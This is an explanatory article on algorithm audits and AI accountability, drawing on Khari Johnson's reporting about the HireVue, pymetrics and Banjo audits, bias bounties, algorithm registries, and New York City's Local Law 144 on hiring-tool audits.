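# Khari Johnson's reporting on algorithm audits and AI accountability

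## Who is Khari Johnson, and what is an algorithm audit?

Khari Johnson is an American technology reporter who has covered artificial intelligence since 2016. That year, the news site VentureBeat made him the first hire for its AI Channel, a small reporting team, according to his biography at the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab. There he wrote AI Weekly, a column on current issues in the field. He later became a senior staff writer at WIRED, and then the first technology reporter at CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California. The year he joined, CalMatters bought The Markup, which investigates technology, and he now works for the combined newsroom.

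CalMatters' staff profile, *Khari Johnson*, describes his early stories as consumer technology coverage "driven by products and profit". According to the profile, human rights abuses and extreme imbalances of power turned him toward the public interest, and he now looks for people harmed by AI and wants to "demand accountability". He therefore takes a side on whether AI makers should answer for harm, which is a good reason to read his articles alongside the papers and laws they describe.

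Johnson has written about audits repeatedly. His WIRED article of 2 December 2021, *The Movement to Hold AI Accountable Gains More Steam*, covered the push to audit algorithms and hold their makers accountable. His recent CalMatters story, listed on Jefferson Public Radio's *Khari Johnson* page, covers plans for mandatory AI audits in California and dozens of countries.

### What different audits can see

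An algorithm audit is an examination of a named automated system, by people who didn't build it, against a stated standard or claim. The standard matters as much as the auditor's independence, because an auditor can't check whether a hiring tool is fair until someone defines "fair". One definition that an auditor could check is that the tool passes women at no less than 80% of the rate at which it passes men.

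Researchers commonly classify audits as first-, second- or third-party. The AI Now Institute, a research group on AI policy, recommends this classification for distinguishing the parties and their incentives. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors it pays carry out second-party audits, and outsiders with no stake in the system carry out third-party audits.

Internal auditors have the most access. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that these auditors can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model, and speak to its engineers, before launch. Outsiders usually get only a system's outputs, for example by sending it queries, because companies protect the rest as trade secrets. They also tend to audit a system after it has already affected people. According to Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box*, an interview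 with a researcher who co-wrote a book on auditing, most AI audits take place without the company's consent or cooperation.

Auditors can still learn a good deal from a system's outputs alone. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial facial analysis systems from the outside and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. An audit like that can't trace the gap to a particular dataset or design decision. A hired auditor may be able to if the contract gives access to the right files, but then the client has a say in which files the auditor sees, and usually in whether anyone else reads the result.

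Two other instruments are often called audits but are not. One is the algorithmic impact assessment, a document, usually written by a system's developer or user, that describes whom the system may harm and what will be done about it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) cites Canada, whose government built its directive on automated decision-making around such assessments. They can cover intentions and foreseeable harms that no outsider could infer from the system's outputs, but they are forecasts by an interested party and need not include any measurements.

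An algorithm registry is a public list of the automated systems an organisation uses, with each system's purpose and the person responsible for it. Readers have to trust that the entries are accurate.

### The four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring tools lean on one piece of arithmetic. Suppose 100 men and 80 women take an automated screening test, and 40 of the men and 24 of the women pass. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who pass:

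- men: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- women: 24 / 80 = 0.30

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For the women, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this test would draw attention.

The rule comes from 1978 guidelines applied by several agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies "generally" regard a ratio under four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, with exceptions in both directions. A ratio under four-fifths may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical. A higher ratio may still count if the difference is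 both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some applicants from applying.

The worked example falls under the small-numbers exception. Had two more women passed, the ratio would have been 0.81, above the threshold. By a standard significance test, if there were no underlying difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. With ten times as many candidates and the same pass rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A low ratio also does not prove that a test is unlawful. Under the guidelines, an employer may keep a test with an adverse impact if it has validated the test, which means showing by accepted methods that it is related to job performance.

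The guidelines may soon be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that they violate the Constitution by pressuring employers into racial discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, and according to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that even without the guidelines, employers could still be liable for neutral-looking practices that fall harder on one group. The impact ratio is also used outside federal rules, most visibly in New York City's Local Law 144, the 2021 law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

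### An audit from the inside: SMACTR

By 2020, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but it was unclear whether these changed anything. VentureBeat recounted in April 2020 that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had read one of the OECD's AI principles to engineers he worked with, and they told him the wording would not affect how they did their jobs. The site's coverage that year followed researchers who were trying to replace such statements with checks that people could carry out. Johnson wrote its January and April articles on the subject.

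In January, VentureBeat reported on the framework that Raji and colleagues were presenting at a conference in Barcelona. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Raji did the work as a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include Google. The team named the framework SMACTR, after its five stages, and illustrated it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile.

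- Scoping. Auditors establish what the system is for and which principles it is supposed to meet. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, and hardly touch the system itself.
- Mapping. They record who is building what, interview the people involved, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and what would follow. For the child abuse tool, a false alarm may break up a family and a missed case may leave a child dead. The smile detector may fail people with autism, or people from cultures where one doesn't smile for photographs.
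- Artifact collection. They work through a checklist of the documents that ought to exist. These include a model card (how developers built the model, what it is for, how it performs for different groups) and a datasheet with similar details about the training data. The datasheet for the smile detector reveals that nearly 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. Where documents are missing, auditors may make the product team write them.
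- Testing. They feed the system inputs chosen to make it fail, then draw up a chart that ranks each risk as high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity.
- Reflection. They compare the results with the principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers, and compile a design history file, an idea taken from medical devices, which forms the basis of the final report. The photo booth gets approval once the developers have retrained the model on more varied faces and made the automatic trigger optional. The child abuse tool may stall or be dropped.

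The main weakness of internal audits, which the paper acknowledges, is that auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with whatever they audit, and without care the audit could turn into "reputation management". VentureBeat's article repeated this warning.

The paper has other gaps. It uses the company's own principles as the standard, so a company with vague principles gets a lenient audit. Raji and colleagues don't say which systems a company should audit, or how similar error rates must be across groups for a system to be acceptable. Both clients are invented, so the paper offers no evidence that its procedure changes what companies release. Its best argument on accountability is indirect. An internal audit would leave records that outside auditors could use, but only if the company shares them.

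### Checks from the outside: verifiable claims and bias bounties

Three months later Brundage and colleagues, a group of 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, asked how people outside a company could tell whether its statements about its systems were true. Their central idea is the verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement that people can test with evidence and arguments. They observed that passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions around it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity. Without something comparable, AI developers would keep facing accusations of ethics washing, which means using the appearance of ethical review to gain approval without changing anything.

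The paper makes ten recommendations. For example, developers should run red team exercises, in which people play the attacker to find flaws, and share more information about incidents. Standards bodies should work out what records a safety-critical system must keep so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Governments should pay for computing power so that academics can test industry's claims.

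On third-party auditing, the authors proposed giving auditors privileged, secured access to private material, so that trade secrecy would not block their work. In principle, this would combine an insider's view with an outsider's independence. Funding is harder to settle. The authors suggested that audited companies, large firms in the industry or taxpayers could pay, but an auditor paid directly by the company it audits has an incentive to please that company. One possible solution they discussed is a "regulatory market," in which government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design and run the detailed oversight. They wanted private auditing to complement government regulation, not replace it. They recommended only that a task force research how to conduct and fund such audits. By their account, the field had no established techniques for auditing AI in 2020.

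VentureBeat led its April article with the idea of a bias bounty. Software companies already paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who reported security flaws, and Rubinovitz (2018), later one of the 59 authors, had suggested doing the same for bias. Rubinovitz noted that an average company paid $100 to $1,000 per flaw and that Facebook disclosed $880,000 in such payments for 2017. Bias bounties would give people who notice bias a formal way to report it and a reason to do so, where otherwise they might go to the press or tell nobody.

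Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the analogy with security is loose. A developer running a bias bounty has to decide how severe a bias is, how much to pay for a report of it, when to disclose it, and what to do if there is no ready fix. Brundage and colleagues also thought there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. They still recommended pilots because so few people outside the companies were looking for bias.

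### Johnson's case for registries

In the last week of September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registries of the algorithms their city governments use. Johnson covered the launch for VentureBeat in *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries*. According to the article, each entry listed the datasets behind a system, how the city used it, what role humans played, how officials had assessed it for bias or risk, and the name and contact details of the person responsible. Amsterdam's registry had only a handful of entries, and the city promised to add the rest. Johnson also reported that New York City had set up a task force in 2017 to document its own algorithms, and that members later complained they could not get information about them from city agencies.

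Later that week, Johnson took a position in his AI Weekly column of 2 October in VentureBeat, which discussed the registries alongside a scandal at Twitter. Twitter's photo-cropping software seemed to keep white faces in the frame more often than black ones. It used a saliency algorithm, a model that predicts which part of an image people will look at. Users had discovered the pattern by running their own tests. Two Twitter executives then wrote that the company had assessed the algorithm in 2017 and found no racial or gender bias, and that failing to publish the analysis had been "an oversight". A Twitter engineer, however, said that the initial assessment had found some evidence of bias. Twitter still did not release the results.

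Beyond his reporting, Johnson argued that companies should have to register their algorithms too. If the law had required this, he said, researchers and the public might have known about the cropping algorithm without having to run their own tests. He was glad that so many people had tried it out, but "it didn't have to be that difficult". He thought the scandal was worse because many users had no idea that AI was cropping their pictures.

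He is right about that last part, and a registry would have fixed it. The bias itself would have been harder to fix. An entry modelled on Amsterdam's would have included the company's own assessment of the system, and in 2020 Twitter said it had found no bias. A reader would have known that there was a system to test, but would probably still have needed to test it. The case for registries is stronger if their purpose is to show outside auditors where to look.

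*Image Cropping on Twitter*, a research paper on the algorithm published in May 2021, dealt with fairness metrics and their limitations. That August, sixteen months after Brundage and colleagues had called for pilots of bias bounties, Twitter held one for the cropping algorithm, which it had already switched off. Outsiders could inspect the model and report problems, as described in Fortune's *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (2021).

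## What did his reporting show about early audits?

In 2021 Johnson covered two audits for VentureBeat, one of HireVue, whose software scores job interviews, and one of Banjo, a surveillance company with a contract in Utah. Critics could now debate finished audits rather than proposals. The table compares the two with an audit of pymetrics, another hiring company, because the auditors there had far more access.

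| | HireVue | pymetrics | Banjo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a consultancy | Computer scientists at Northeastern University | Utah's state auditor |
| What the auditor examined | Documents and interviews about one use of the software | Source code, data and internal documents for one product | The contract, and the product against the company's claims |
| Who paid | HireVue | pymetrics, through a grant to the university | The state, through a public office |
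| What readers could see | An eight-page report, after signing a legal agreement | A research paper, the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted report | A seven-page letter and advice on buying software |
| What the result could prove | What HireVue said it did about bias, and what worried people | That the code tested models for bias as pymetrics claimed | That the product appeared to lack the advertised AI |

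### HireVue: "work as advertised"

More than 700 companies used HireVue, including Delta, Hilton and Unilever. Most had people review the recorded interviews. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) that only about 20% used the predictive scoring.

HireVue had scored candidates partly by analyzing their faces. In 2019 an executive said that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments and passed an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who wrote *Weapons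 of Math Destruction*, runs the firm.

HireVue had started phasing out facial analysis before ORCAA began its audit, so the audit did not cause the change. The company said in its announcement that advances in language processing had made the feature redundant, but Parker told Johnson that negative news coverage had also played a part.

ORCAA audited HireVue's software in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, in which applicants for early-career jobs answered questions on camera and played psychometric games. Algorithms turned the results into scores for eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability. The top-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and asked people how the system could fail and what that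 would mean for them, including HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then plotted their concerns on a grid, identified possible "dealbreakers", and worked out a list of repairs with the company.

Johnson reported that ORCAA's HireVue audit contained no analysis of training data or code. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited ORCAA's access and that the auditors had focused on how the algorithm affected people.

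Interviews can reveal problems that don't show up in code, such as ORCAA's finding that some candidates didn't understand what the assessment was looking for. The audit also prompted an analysis of "thresholding", in which the software sets aside a video with too little content to score and sends it to a human. This happened to about 5% of videos, at different rates for different ethnic groups. HireVue traced the gap largely to very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It then changed the algorithm to score short answers, which closed the gap in thresholding. ORCAA did not report whether those candidates fared better or worse as a result.

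Readers had to rely on HireVue to know whether the scores themselves were biased. ORCAA described the company's rules in detail: HireVue compares pass rates by gender, age, race and ethnicity, and will not release an assessment if a gap is both statistically significant and large by a measure built on the four-fifths rule. But the report gives no impact ratio for any real assessment. ORCAA did write that the models accurately predict the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but a model can match its human reviewers perfectly and still inherit their biases.

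ORCAA's main finding was that "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", meaning the assessments it had audited. HireVue's press release (2021) replaced "The" with "[HireVue]", which made the finding sound like a verdict on the company's assessments in general. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), a blog post from the same day, added the company's name without the brackets. The press release named the audited use case but called it "representative", although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

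Alex Engler, who studied AI governance at the Brookings Institution, wrote in Fast Company that HireVue had engaged in ethics washing by mischaracterising the audit, and that it cared more about "favorable press than legitimate introspection". Parker denied mischaracterising the results and told Johnson he was proud of them. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, said the lack of legal standards and requirements had contributed to any complaints people had about how the results came out.

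Engler was right about the press release. Appel's answer helps explain why nothing stopped HireVue, but a company doesn't need a legal standard to quote its auditor accurately. ORCAA also made the exaggeration easy by writing a broad, quotable verdict on a narrow audit. It is less clear whether this was ethics washing, if the term means changing nothing. HireVue reported several changes after the audit, including clearer instructions for candidates, but ORCAA wrote that it had taken the company's word for these without checking.

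HireVue had promised more audits, and in April 2021 it released a second one it had commissioned, on its use of workplace psychology (HireVue, 2021). It later decided to stop analysing vocal tone too. According to TechTarget, customers had expressed "nonspecific concerns", though Parker said the reason was that the feature no longer had predictive value.

### What the auditing firms asked for

Johnson's article on the dispute, *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, appeared in VentureBeat in January 2021. He interviewed people at ORCAA and two other young auditing firms, Parity and bnh.ai. People at all three wanted the law to require audits, particularly of algorithms used in decisions that greatly affect people's lives. Patrick Hall, chief scientist at bnh.ai, thought "the final answer is federal regulation" and cited banking, where Federal Reserve guidance already called for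 audits of statistical models.

The firms had an obvious commercial interest in such laws, which Johnson noted would in effect create a market for them. But voluntary audits also had a real problem. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem that their company couldn't fix and could no longer plausibly deny knowing about. If so, the companies most worried about their algorithms are the least likely to volunteer for an audit.

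Appel said that an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered. He wanted companies to disclose audit reports the way publicly traded companies disclose financial statements, and he suggested a public comment period for algorithms. Of the firms' proposals, disclosure would have made the most difference to the HireVue dispute, because anyone could have compared the press release with the report without first signing an agreement. Requiring only an audit would have changed little, because HireVue already had one.

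Parity's founder, Rumman Chowdhury, wanted common professional standards, set by government or by a body such as the engineering association IEEE, and suggested that government could require auditors to have training or certification. She was more sympathetic than some critics to companies protecting trade secrets, and thought it unfair to make them share all their data and models, especially since the company under audit might be a startup. Still, she told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before publication.

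Her harshest warnings to Johnson were about her own industry. She said auditing startups under pressure to grow revenue might put their names to weak audits, and some would sell "ethics washing to companies under the guise of algorithmic auditing". She feared that without standards, auditors would compete down to the lowest common denominator. Certification might help with incompetence, but certified auditors would still be under pressure to win clients.

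She also thought clients expected too much of audits. "An audit's just a report," she said, and it would not fix everything or even identify every problem. Andrew Burt, managing director of bnh.ai, wanted periodic reviews instead of a single audit because data changes, developers alter their models, and companies put the same model to new uses.

### pymetrics opens its code

Auditors can examine trade secrets without publishing them, and pymetrics let a university team do so in 2020. The company sold employers a screening test made of games. For each job, a client's best employees played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played similarly. If those employees were mostly from one demographic group, the model might learn that group's habits instead of the traits that made people good at the job.

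In 2018 VentureBeat reported that pymetrics had released Audit AI, the tool it used to detect bias in its algorithms, as open-source software. Audit AI tests whether an algorithm favours or disadvantages a trait at a statistically significant rate, but the algorithm's creator has to fix any bias it finds. Other companies could now run the same tests, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether pymetrics ran them properly on its own models.

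That was roughly the question that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, set out to answer. pymetrics claimed that every model it released had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in tests before launch. The Northeastern team received a blank copy of the program that pymetrics' data scientists used to build models, along with seven completed versions from client projects. One came with its full data, and most of the work concerned that one. The team asked five questions:

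- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company's documents described? It did, for two gender categories and five racial and ethnic ones.
- Did the models train on demographic data? They did not. Only a separate set of players, used for selecting and testing models, carried those labels.
- Could a dishonest client get a biased model past the tests? The auditors assumed a client who could send in any training data it liked, for example by having one employee play the games 50 times and inventing 50 people. They tampered with the data but could not get a biased model through.
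- Could an employee do it? The software would not have stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.
- Did the treatment of missing data distort the tests? pymetrics filled gaps with the median value, and some groups had more gaps than others. The auditors tried other methods of filling them and found no substantive change in the model's ratios.

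The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. Leaving out combinations could hide large disparities. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups take a test, and 30 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women pass. The pass rate is 40% for men, women, Black candidates and white candidates alike, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1. Yet Black women pass at 0.6 times the rate of white women. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in examining such combinations, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have exposed it to legal challenge.

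The team also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use. The bias tests used past players who had volunteered their demographic details, and the auditors could not directly establish whether those players resembled future applicants. A pass therefore meant that the company's pre-launch procedure worked as described, not that any particular employer's hiring was fair.

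pymetrics paid for all this, so it was a hired audit, though one with unusual protections. The money went to the university as a grant, and all of it arrived before the team delivered its findings. pymetrics did not know the tests in advance. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has posted the contract, the budget and the final report, with one section redacted. Four of the research paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. Wilson and colleagues call the arrangement a "cooperative audit". Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, draw a harder line and class any auditor with a contractual relationship to the target as internal.

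Engler compared the two hiring audits in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* and judged the pymetrics one much more thorough, although it did not disclose bias statistics for finished models. He thought it relevant that ORCAA depended on clients while the academics had other income. That may well matter, but two cases can't show it, and if Zuloaga's account is right, ORCAA could have asked for the data and code. The auditors also used different methods. ORCAA specialises in asking people what could go wrong, whereas the Northeastern team were computer scientists testing a precise claim.

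Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity had launched a certification course for AI auditors, was unimpressed by both companies' reports and called such reports "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). This seems too harsh on the Northeastern team, who tested a stated claim and were free to publish a failure. But pymetrics had chosen the claim, and nobody could have penalised the company for failing. Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) defines accountability as an outside body's power to request information, discuss it and impose sanctions. The auditors could request and discuss information, but their only sanction was the threat of bad publicity.

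### Banjo: an audit that found no AI

Banjo claimed that its Live Time system could detect shootings, child abductions and traffic accidents from video footage or social media. In April 2020, news broke that its chief executive, Damien Patton, had pleaded guilty to involvement in a 1990 shooting at a synagogue. Utah halted its $20.7 million contract with the company, and the attorney general, Sean Reyes, asked the state auditor, John Dougall, to review it. Privacy and algorithmic bias were among the main concerns.

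Johnson reported in VentureBeat in April 2021 that Dougall had found no biased algorithm in Live Time because, as far as he could tell, it contained no AI. Banjo had told the commission assisting him that it did not use techniques that met the industry's definition of artificial intelligence. The Utah State Auditor's *State Auditor announces the release of a review of Banjo, Inc* describes a dashboard that could help a skilled analyst.

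The company's statement is weak evidence because Banjo had reason to advertise AI when it wanted the contract and to disown it once officials were looking for biased AI. But Dougall had other grounds. He found no Twitter data in the system, although Banjo had indicated that it had an agreement to gather such data. He also found that the attorney general's office had accepted, without validating it, Banjo's account of how Live Time helped "solve" a simulated child abduction, a result that a skilled operator might also have got.

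Reyes commended the investigation and said its finding of no discrimination matched his own office's conclusion. But his office had failed to notice that Live Time lacked AI, its main selling point. Dougall's office thought misuse of personal data was much less likely than people had feared, but it found that the state should not have permitted the way Live Time connected to certain public safety systems.

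ORCAA and the Northeastern team both examined systems that existed more or less as described, while Dougall's review examined whether the vendor was selling what it claimed to sell. Johnson concluded that officials must evaluate such claims before they award a contract. Dougall's commission had published principles and questions for government buyers that February, and his office believed these would probably have prevented the problems in Utah. The office added that other vendors might have been able to meet the lower requirements if the state had known how little Live Time could do.

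## What does New York City's hiring-audit law require, and what has it achieved?

Local Law 144 requires employers that use hiring software to have it audited and publish the results, which is part of what the auditing firms Johnson had interviewed wanted. Council Member Laurie Cumbo introduced the bill in 2020, and Johnson noted the proposal in January 2021, the month he covered the HireVue dispute. The City Council passed it that November, 38 to 4. His WIRED article came out three weeks later, while the bill was with Mayor Bill de Blasio. De Blasio returned it unsigned on 13 December, and it became law without his approval, according to the certificate attached to New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021).

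People who wanted regulation disagreed about whether this law was worth having. Civil rights groups feared biased tools would be approved under it without real scrutiny. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2021) that the bill had been weakened until it effectively required employers only to obey existing civil rights law. She also objected that it left out age and disability. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, agreed that the law was vague but still thought it was worth having.

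Givens was right about the omissions, but the new law did require employers to publish how each group fared in their screening, which federal civil rights law didn't. How much the law added depended on the rules that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to write.

DCWP set the fines first, in a penalty schedule that took effect in August 2022 as part of a broader rule, *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters*. It proposed rules for the audit that September, revised them in December, and adopted a final version in April 2023. The law was supposed to take effect on 1 January 2023, but enforcement did not begin until 5 July.

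### Which tools count, and who may audit them

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement.

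DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore applies if an employer bases 40% of its decision on a score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references. It doesn't apply if the score and the interview count for half each and the score never overrules anything. The software could be identical in both cases, and nobody outside the company can see the weights.

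For the rules to cover a tool, a computer must also have helped choose its inputs and the weight given to each. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) points out that this exempts software whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

Vendors that build these tools have no duties under the law. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to jurisdiction, since vendors are unlikely to be based in New York City. A vendor may arrange an audit and give it to its customers, but if there is no audit, the employer faces a fine.

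The auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". Anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool is disqualified, as is anyone who, during the audit, works for or has a financial interest in the vendor or an employer using the tool. The rules don't stop those companies from paying the auditor, and in practice they do. They also don't require the training or certification that Rumman Chowdhury had suggested to Johnson.

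### How the audit handles scores

If a tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor must calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The city requires more in this respect than the pymetrics audit covered, because the pymetrics auditors had agreed not to test combinations. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

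Many tools only give scores, and the employer decides how high is high enough. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above that median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's. The city's rules illustrate this with an invented employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit":

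- 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.
- 64.2% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 37.5% of white applicants do, so the ratio for white applicants is 0.58.
- 75% of Hispanic or Latino men and 25% of Asian women do, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

This employer could publish its table and keep using the tool unchanged, because neither Local Law 144 nor the rules set a minimum ratio for passing. The employer might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

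A fixed pass mark would have been unreliable for small groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city could have required a test of statistical significance, or made employers investigate gaps that were both large and unlikely to be due to chance, but it did neither.

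The median causes a different problem, because employers rarely interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women. Women get interviews at a quarter of the rate men do, and the required table would not show this. Holistic AI, an auditing firm, warned in a January 2023 comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that scores forming two clusters could make the metric misleading.

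Audits should normally use historical data, meaning results from real use of the tool, and may pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on other companies' data if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the published summary must explain why and say where the test data came from.

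### What employers must disclose

Each audit is valid for one year. Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the tool's latest audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

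An employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days beforehand. Applicants can also ask in writing what data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rules don't require employers to provide one, so an applicant who dislikes the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

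NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, objected in a comment to the department that the ten-day wait would worsen staff shortages. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. The final rules let employers post the notice on their careers page, and a permanent notice there would seem to avoid most of the delay. But applicants can miss it more easily than an email.

Another commenter objected that the law doesn't cover hiring done without automated tools, although a recruiter may spend ten seconds on a CV and record no reason for rejecting it. This is a fair complaint about how useful the published numbers are to applicants. A ratio of 0.75 looks bad, but human recruiters, who don't have to be audited, might do worse.

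The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. It could be higher if the city treated each applicant who got no notice as a separate violation, but they found the law unclear on how to count them.

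### Why so few audits appeared

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These numbers don't prove widespread violations. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it hasn't made public, or have posted one where the students didn't find it. Employers may legally send the notices by email. Only some of these explanations involve a breach, and an investigator looking at a website can't tell which one applies. The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that the public can count the employers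 that comply with the law but not those that break it.

They also point out that a low ratio published on a company's website could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines. O'Neil had described the same fear in 2021, when companies' lawyers were turning down voluntary audits. The law made audits compulsory but left employers a lot of room to decide that they didn't need one.

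Groves and colleagues found similar problems from the auditors' side. They interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 and analysed the last round of public comments on the rules. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In their account, industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a tool so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about what a legitimate auditor was. Some saw their job as helping clients reduce discrimination, although the law in effect required them only to produce a table.

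Sixteen interviews can't establish how many companies considered themselves exempt, and some auditors with published audits declined to take part. Some of the researchers had also taken sides in the public comments. Still, the interviews offer a plausible explanation for the missing reports, and the text of the rules supports it, because an employer can exempt itself from the law by giving a score slightly less weight.

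### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took six people hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

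In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, rather than sex alone, so the city's requirement to test combinations revealed gaps that simpler audits could have hidden.

Wright and colleagues had found that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, which is compatible with the 53% figure because each audit can report many ratios. A full table under the city's rules has 23 (2 for sex, 7 for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations). If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about six in ten audits would contain at least one ratio below that level. So the 53% figure is not strong evidence that half the tools discriminate, particularly as some of the groups are tiny. The published audits may also look better than the unpublished ones, since employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish.

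Missing data is the bigger problem. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several cases the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. For example, if 45 of a group's 100 known applicants passed and the most successful group passed at 50%, the reported ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. But there may be another 50 applicants whose race is unknown. If all 50 belong to this group and none passed, its selection rate is 45 / 150 = 0.30 and the ratio falls to 0.60. If all 50 passed, the rate is 95 / 150 = 0.63 and the ratio rises to 1.27.

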